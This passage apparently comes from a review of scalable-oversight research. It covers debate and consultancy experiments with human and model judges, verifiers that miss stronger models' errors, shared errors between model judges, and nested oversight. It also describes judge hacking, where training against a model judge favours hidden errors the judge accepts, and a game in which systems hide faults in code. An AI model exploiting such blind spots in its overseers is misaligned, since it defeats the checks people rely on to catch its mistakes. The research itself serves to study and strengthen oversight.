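Michael and colleagues didn't measure unaided judges, but nearly all of their judges initially gave each answer a probability close to 50%. In their study, debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 argued badly. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

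### Finding the evidence and judging it

Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions to compare how judges did with and without access to the evidence. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions with pictures, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters, and four models served as judges.

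When only the debaters had the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. On the text questions without an article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B did worse than when it answered alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the questions with pictures, judges did about as well after a debate as when they answered alone.

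A debate can help a judge who hasn't read the text because the debaters quote relevant passages and challenge each other's claims about them. A judge who already has the text needs only the challenges. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model judge scored 48% without the story, 76% after a debate and 92.5% with the story, so debate closed about 62% of the gap. Much of that gain probably came from the quotes, which would fit the 90-second experiment, where the passages helped but the arguments didn't.

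An opponent also changes which passages the judge sees. Suppose the clerk at the small firm has to decide whether a supplier may raise its prices this year, and she doesn't have the contract. Alice quotes clause 12, which allows an increase every January. Bob quotes clause 40, which suspends clause 12 for the first two years. If the clerk knows that both quotes are genuine and that the contract is a year old, she can rule for Bob without reading anything else. If she had heard only from Alice, she would have had to guess that something like clause 40 existed and ask for it.

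Michael and colleagues found that human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), yet judges were wrong more often after consultancy. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument (some verdicts had both faults). Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of error in debates was a weak case from the honest debater, who had usually picked poor quotes.

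The judge in these experiments relies heavily on the software that checks quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not find out. The checked quotes are a simple example of a local knowledge advantage, since the judge knows almost nothing about the story but can be certain that these few sentences are in it.

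None of this tests the main idea of the 2018 proposal, that debaters can narrow a large disagreement to one small step. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change in accuracy. If the later rounds had been narrowing the question, removing them should have lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained and tested mostly on answering questions directly, and they suggest training judges for the task.

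### The dispute over consultancy

Debate nearly always beats consultancy, but this may be partly because the consultant is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose that rate to represent a worst case and to start judges at even odds, as in a debate. A real model might be right much more often.

Their own figures show how much this assumption affects the result. Judges believed human consultants who defended the wrong answer 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. With a consultant who was right nine times in ten, the same judges would have been right

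$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.60 \approx 0.85,$$

or about 85% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate.

Overall accuracy gives an incomplete picture. Judges accepted the wrong answer in 16% of debates, much less often than when a consultant argued for one. This comparison doesn't depend on how often the consultant is wrong, but it does depend on which wrong answers the consultant defends, because a model's own mistakes tend to fall on hard questions. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been told to defend one.

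In open consultancy, where the consultant always chose its own side, judges found its right and wrong answers about equally convincing, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Kenton and colleagues also ran an "open debate", in which one model defended the answer it preferred and a copy of it argued against that answer. Judges rejected more right answers than they had in open consultancy, but also far more wrong ones.

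An example with made-up acceptance rates shows why this trade can be worth making. Suppose the model's answer is right 84% of the time, as Gemini's was on the text questions without an article. After open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. After open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are slightly less accurate after debate (75%) than after consultancy (77%). But only 11% of the answers accepted after debate are wrong, compared with 16% after consultancy, the same as the model's own error rate.

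Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gain in accuracy from more persuasive debaters, and no clear trend on questions without an article.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a judge believes whatever a model chooses to argue. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability the judge gives the true answer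 after a model has argued for it, and $p_F$ the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one instead. The "agent score difference" is

$$\ln p_T - \ln p_F.$$

If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. If a judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. Calculating the difference doesn't require an estimate of how often a consultant will lie.

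They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge could read each problem in full, although some of the arguing models also had a calculator. For these results they used a different scoring rule, under which the difference works out to $2(p_T - p_F)$. Halving their scores therefore gives the average number of percentage points by which the judge favoured the truth:

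| What the judge heard | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 61 points |
| A consultant who answered questions | 14 to 18 points |
| A debate | 68 to 71 points |

Debate gave the best results, but it added less than ten points to the judge's score without help. Consultancy was far worse than no help, so it is a very weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation itself gave consultants a chance to manipulate the judge. But the consultants also had different instructions from the models that made a single argument, so the conversation may not fully explain the result.

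The test was small and measured averages. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want later work to examine worst cases, because a system could do serious harm with a single piece of vulnerable code. The measure also relies on models that can imitate a dishonest system well when told to.

### Facts the judge has not learned

Judges of the fictional stories had no reason to favour either answer before hearing the arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who might already hold a false belief. They wrote true and false statements on 100 points about ten developments in science and technology, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. One true statement was that in 2022 the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second.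 In the false version, it was the first public petascale computer, which would make it a thousand times slower.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no source text to quote, so a judge who lacked the facts had to decide which side's claims were believable. Each human judge saw a single debate or consultancy and chose a statement both before and after it. About half of the judges started with the correct general belief about the topic, such as that exascale computers exist.

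The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but made people more confident.

Chance may explain some of the gain. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. For a group that size, the margin of error around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some of its improvement might have happened if people had just guessed again. The two groups ended about nine points apart, which could also be chance.

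Other parts of the study support a real but moderate effect. People in another condition read the same kind of debate before discussing it in small groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and the discussion itself added nothing. When the researchers combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but they come from the same people's judgments and are not new evidence.

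After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different point within the same topic. A judge persuaded that Frontier was an exascale computer, for example, should also do better on other questions about exascale computing. Their accuracy was 58.4%, close to the main group's but not significantly better than guessing.

Confident verdicts were more reliable. People who had read a debate were right in 61% of all their verdicts, and in 74% of those they made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges had verified quotes, verdicts at a similar level of confidence were right 94% of the time. The verified quotes may well be part of the reason for the higher accuracy, though the questions were also different.

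Factors unrelated to the truth also influence human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that argumentative style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges. The table shows the results when the researchers had not told the models what to believe.

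| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The paper's title slightly overstates these results. GPT-5.2 corrected its judgments, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debate, though that could be chance. Sonnet's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate had no clear advantage over hearing one side for that judge.

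Carro and colleagues suggest that a debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most people had never read about Frontier, but the models probably had. The debaters could therefore give the models little new information, and a good argument for the false statement could only make their verdicts worse. This explanation fits the hidden-article experiments, in which the judge could not have known the answer beforehand.

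This explanation doesn't account for Gemma, which had the most to learn but did no better than chance. The small Gemma model used by Kenton and colleagues also judged poorly. A judge may need to know little enough to learn from the debate but be capable enough to tell which side is making sense. Carro and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise linked the benefit of debate to having critics who could classify answers better than the judge.

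In further tests, the researchers told model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. When told to hold the false one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about the specific statements only 3.5% of the time before a debate and 20.2% afterwards, while GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. These figures may therefore reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it weighs evidence.

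Groups of model judges did not reliably do better than single ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from groups where two of the three copies had been told the truth, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% before they talked to 81.9% afterwards. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models.

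### Debaters who may change their minds

Debate makes each side keep defending its answer, even after it has seen a better argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop that rule. Two models that disagree look for the claim their disagreement depends on (the "crux"). Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict.

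The researchers used 620 hard questions from three tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, on which one of the two models had initially been right and the other wrong. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, could see the whole question but got only about 20% right alone. They averaged 49.2% after a debate, about the same as choosing between the two answers by coin toss, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. When they read separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them, they got 57.0%, so on these questions debate led to less accurate verdicts than separate arguments did.

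In a comparison that added GPT-4 as a stronger judge, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better on average with disagreement resolution than with debate, but the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues think weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed answer than to settle an argument between experts, while stronger judges can learn something from the argument.

However, there is little sign that the judges verified anything. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often those agreed answers were correct. Always following the better model of each pair, without any discussion, would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time. The weakest judge gained and the stronger judges lost because the method hardly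 used their judgment.

A judge that accepts whatever the two models agree on will also accept their shared mistakes. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time before it talked to GPT-4o. After the two had resolved their disagreements, the judges' verdicts were right only about 38% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the right answer. If one were not, it would only have to persuade the other to get a wrong answer accepted.

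## Do errors become harder to catch as the system grows stronger?

Suppose a firm replaces a system with a better one but keeps the same overseer. The new system makes fewer mistakes, but the overseer may catch a smaller share of them if they are less obvious. Experimenters can measure this by having one fixed model check wrong answers from weaker and stronger models. Nobody trained the stronger models against that checker, so any change in the share it catches comes from the kinds of mistakes the models make.

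### One verifier, weaker and stronger generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters check one another's work. Each model answered about 4,400 questions from 12 tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged a sample of answers from all 15 models. The verifiers could read the question and the whole worked answer but had no reference answer.

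Most verifiers accepted most of the correct answers, and nearly all of those from the strongest generators. But they got much worse at rejecting wrong answers as the generators improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. That example may overstate the effect of generator strength, because both Qwen models come from the same developer and may miss the same errors. Still, the trend was similar for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects.

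Harder questions don't seem to explain the decline, because the researchers used only questions that every generator had got wrong at least once for this comparison. Harder questions mainly led verifiers to reject more correct answers, and did not consistently make wrong answers harder to reject. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, gives false rejection rates of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so their own mistakes could lead them to reject a correct answer.

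A stronger system's errors can be harder to see. Suppose two models are asked to solve $x^2 = 5x$. The weaker one might correctly get $x = 5$ in one line and then give 4 as its final answer. The stronger one might divide both sides by $x$, get 5, confirm that 25 = 25 and give 5 as the only solution. It has missed $x = 0$, because dividing by $x$ is valid only if $x$ is not zero. Every later line is consistent with that mistake, so a verifier looking for contradictions will find none.

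Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern when they read individual answers. They then had a separate model look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and it found fewer in the answers of stronger generators. This fits the explanation, but they did not test whether verifiers would accept more of a weak model's answers if the surface errors were removed.

A stronger generator can still leave the user with a smaller share of wrong answers. Suppose the weaker generator gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and the stronger one gets 800 right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. With the false acceptance rates above, the verifier removes 340 of the weaker generator's 500 errors, and 26% of the answers it accepts are wrong. It removes 34 of the stronger generator's 200 errors, and 19% of the answers it accepts are wrong, only about one percentage point lower than without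 checking.

Zhou and colleagues found that using a stronger verifier made little difference when the generator was strong. GPT-4o improved accuracy on strong generators' answers by at most about 10 points, little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did. Checking helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B, but filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

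### Proofs that experts graded step by step

Zhou and colleagues could tell whether an answer was right from its final result, but every step of a proof has to be checked. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which required proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 200 of the solutions, and marked 42% of the 1,860 steps as wrong. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

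The researchers then tested 29 verifiers on these steps. GPT-5 did best, averaging 86.5% across correct and wrong steps. Weaker verifiers mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones.

In one solution, Gemini showed that two polynomials were equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients must match. This doesn't follow, since $x^2$ and $x$ are different polynomials but both equal 1 when $x = 1$. A verifier with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the error.

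Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. As the verifier, it accepted more than half of all wrong steps and did badly at finding errors in the two stronger models' work. But strength was not the only factor, since GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions than Gemini, yet Gemini's errors were the hardest for both models to catch.

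More encouragingly, Pandit and colleagues also found that each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The small open model gpt-oss-20B verified steps better than Claude Sonnet 4. It improved a lot when it could reason for longer, but taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick verdicts hardly helped. Spending more time on each step may reveal flaws that repeated quick readings miss.

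### Newer models as proof checkers

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on university-level mathematics in *AdvancedMathBench*. They chose 888 model-written proofs that were hard for an automatic verifier to classify, and experts graded each proof. The table compares how well some of the models proved undergraduate theorems with how well they judged these proofs.

| Model | Score for own proofs | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
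|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 62.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.5 | 61.3% | 4.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover in the table but accepted invalid proofs about as often as gpt-oss-120B, by far the worst prover. Across all 11 models in the study, though, better provers tended to be better at rejecting invalid proofs for the right reasons (rank correlation 0.78 on 31 doctoral-level problems). They were not reliably better verifiers overall, partly because GPT-5.5 rejected many valid proofs over harmless omissions and notation choices.

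The study partly supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation. GPT-5.5 made far fewer reasoning errors and left far fewer proofs incomplete than a much weaker model. Its most common failure was misreading the problem or setting out to prove the wrong thing, which can leave the later steps looking sound. But the table compares verifiers rather than provers, so it doesn't test whether stronger models' errors are harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, still relies on the 2025 figures for that question.

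Special training helped a smaller model catch up with GPT-5.5 at checking proofs. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the verifier rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5.

Better instructions can also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs. Average accuracy across valid and invalid proofs ranged from 76.6% for the weakest verifier to 87.7% for the best. The smaller models rejected valid proofs about as often as the larger ones did, but accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning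 and approved it, and sometimes they filled a gap with their own argument without reporting the gap.

Naik and colleagues turned the second habit into a test. They told the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 such instructions, gpt-oss-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors, but with the strictest one alone it found only 108. Rejecting a proof after any one objection would have caused too many false rejections, so the final method accepted a proof if at least eight of 12 verdicts were favourable. This method brought Qwen3.5-35B close to the larger models, which suggests that much of the gap came from where the verifier looked for errors.

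*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a similar gain on a much smaller set of 21 research-level proofs. An ordinary model judge caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. A stricter procedure that checked every step caught all 10 but failed to verify three valid ones.

### Separate ratings for overseers and systems

Engels and colleagues tried to describe how oversight changes with the capability gap in general. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating $E_O$ and the system has rating $E_S$, the overseer wins with probability

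$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_S - E_O)/400}}.$$

With a gap of 400 points in the system's favour, this is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%.

That figure applies when both ratings measure skill at the same contest. An overseer that is 400 points behind in general ability may be closer than that, or even ahead, at a particular oversight task. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating $g$ from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They modelled its rating at a task as

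$$E(g) = E_1 + \alpha\,\big[\min(\max(g, g_1), g_2) - g_1\big].$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to do the task, and small improvements make no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points at the task. Above $g_2$, the model does the task as well as possible, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. The overseer and the system have separate curves because their roles require different skills.

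A task can therefore favour the overseer because the overseer's role is easier at equal general ability, because the overseer's skill rises faster than the system's, or because the system's skill has reached its upper plateau. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of task skill for both sides, but the overseer's role gives it a head start of 300 task points. A system 400 points stronger in general ability is then only 100 points ahead at the task, and the overseer's chance of winning is 36%, compared with 9.1% without the head start.

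The researchers had models play four games: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. As general ability increased, the system's rating hardly changed in Debate and Wargames, while the overseer's rose. In Mafia, both ratings rose, but the overseer's rose faster. In Backdoor Code, where the system hides a fault in a program, the system's rating rose faster than the overseer's.

In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but the overseer was no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it. This differs from what Zhou and colleagues found for ordinary mistakes. A model asked to hide a fault has to choose where to put it, and that skill may not improve in the same way as its mathematical ability.

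### Nested oversight

Developers could oversee increasingly strong models in stages, rather than have a weak model check a much stronger one. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiply the stages' chances of success to get the overall chance.

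Adding stages makes each one easier for the overseer but also adds another chance to fail. In the example with a head start of 300, two stages of 200 general points each would leave the overseer 100 points ahead at the task in each stage. It would have a 64% chance of winning each stage and a 0.64², or about 41%, chance of winning both. One stage gave 36%, and three would give about 38%, so two is the best number. Without the head start, one stage gives 9.1% and two give 5.8%.

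For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of stages in each game, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall further for larger gaps. Debate's higher rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

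These estimates are extrapolations from the fitted lines. In the actual matches of Backdoor Code, even the strongest systems won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. The estimates also assume that no rating levels off at higher ability and that the stages are independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses could affect the judgment of every later overseer. Because the researchers told the models to act as opponents, the results give little evidence about how often a system would try to defeat its overseer.

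### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

An overseer can lose its advantage even when the system it checks is no stronger. Suppose one bookkeeping system checks another, and each would get 5% of entries wrong by itself. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker can catch about 95% of the other system's errors by working out the figures itself. If all their mistakes come from the same outdated tax rule, the checker will catch none, even though it is just as accurate, because it has no information about those entries beyond what the other system has.

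Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the less accurate model also accepts every false claim that the more accurate one accepts, this rises to 5%.

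Real models do share many errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models give the same answers than their accuracy would produce by chance. They then had nine models judge other models' answers without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the link was weaker but still present for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

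Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one comparison, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the companies had announced no connection between the models. If this trend continues, a newer and more accurate judge may be less independent of the system it checks.

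Asking more models doesn't necessarily help catch errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the majority did not always choose it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three commercial models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

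*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses a similar limit on repeated checks. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers. If it has a 20% chance of accepting each one, and its verdicts are independent, only 0.8% will pass three checks. But if it always accepts a particular fifth of the wrong answers and always rejects the rest, 20% will pass however often it repeats the check. The false acceptance rate on a single check is the same in both cases, so developers have to test the verifier repeatedly on the system's own errors to tell them apart.

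### Does a different model family help?

The obvious remedy is to use a checker from another model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that accuracy improved most when the checker came from another family and least when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers, but not their own.

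*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates this effect from a general tendency to accept answers. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. The odds that a verifier would accept a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own. If a verifier accepted 30% of comparable errors by other models, it would accept about 50% of its own at the lower ratio and 79% at the higher one.

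Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit from mixing model families. They had 15 open models judge fixed sets of true and false claims, and used two kinds of probe to read the verdicts from the models' activations. With the first kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

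The formula helps explain why. If two models each accept 30% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 25% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 13.0%. A checker from another family may therefore be a bad choice if it is less accurate.

The two studies don't really contradict each other. Lu and colleagues had models check another model's answers and reasoning, whereas Gorbett and colleagues used claims that neither model had written. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more closely related when one model judges another's work. The benefit of a stronger checker also depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, a model of the same size from another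 family detected errors as well as a much stronger one did. On open trivia questions, a stronger checker helped, probably because it knew more of the answers.

An overseer can sometimes prove that two models share an error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, because one of the claims is false. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and an overseer using only this test could establish that at least 11% were. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct verdicts.

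*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a check that relies less on the overseer's judgment. A small model extracts simple facts from the record of an agent's actions, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. Ordinary model judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents grew larger. This method's accuracy stayed above 90% at every agent size, including when a 7-billion-parameter model checked 72-billion-parameter agents. The logic program doesn't share the agents' blind spots, but the small model that extracts the facts might.

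## Does the advantage survive when the system is trained against its overseer?

An overseer that catches most errors in a fixed set of answers may still fail when its verdicts become the reward in training. Training makes the kinds of answers the overseer accepts more common, including wrong ones it accepts by mistake. The system can therefore learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes instead of answering correctly, which researchers call judge hacking.

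Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 39% contain an error the judge usually notices, and 1% contain a kind of error it never notices. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with errors it usually notices, and all of those with errors it never notices. Its false acceptance rate is about 12%, which looks low. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

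| Training rounds | Correct answers | Answers with hidden errors | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 91% |
| 40 | 47% | 53% | 95% |

The early rounds help because they remove the noticeable errors. After that, training mainly favours hidden errors, because the judge accepts them slightly more often than correct answers. Real training is less regular, but it can go wrong in the same way. The judge's approval keeps rising while accuracy falls, so the reward gives no signal to stop. But if a critic got the judge to accept only 80% of the hidden errors, training would eliminate them, because correct answers would be accepted more often, at 90%.

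### Training with a critic

Kenton, who led the 2024 study of untrained debates, has since tested whether a critic can do this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

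One model played both sides of the debate, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Another run rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, to show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. The other runs used the true answers only to measure results.

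Earlier work on training debaters, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used stories that the judge could not read. Here the judge could read the whole problem, and its only disadvantage was lower ability.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

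Replacing the judge with true answers would have gained 4.67 points over the baseline, and debate gained 2.11 of them. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

This percentage is uncertain because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If the real figure were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same 2.11 points would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

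### Why stable judging matters more than the peak

Finding the peak accuracy in each run requires the true answers, and a developer who had those would not need a model as judge. In the baseline, accuracy declined after the peak while the reward kept rising, so a developer using the reward to decide when to stop would have trained for too long. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so a developer who stopped late would have lost little.

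The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts $A$ correct and $C$ wrong answers, and rejects $B$ wrong and $D$ correct ones, the coefficient is

$$\frac{AB - CD}{\sqrt{(A+C)(A+D)(B+C)(B+D)}}.$$

If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge who accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones scores 0.58. If the wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge accepts 60% of them, the score falls to 0.33, although the system's reward rises from 78% to 84%. The judge's score fell steadily in this way in the baseline but held up for much longer with debate.

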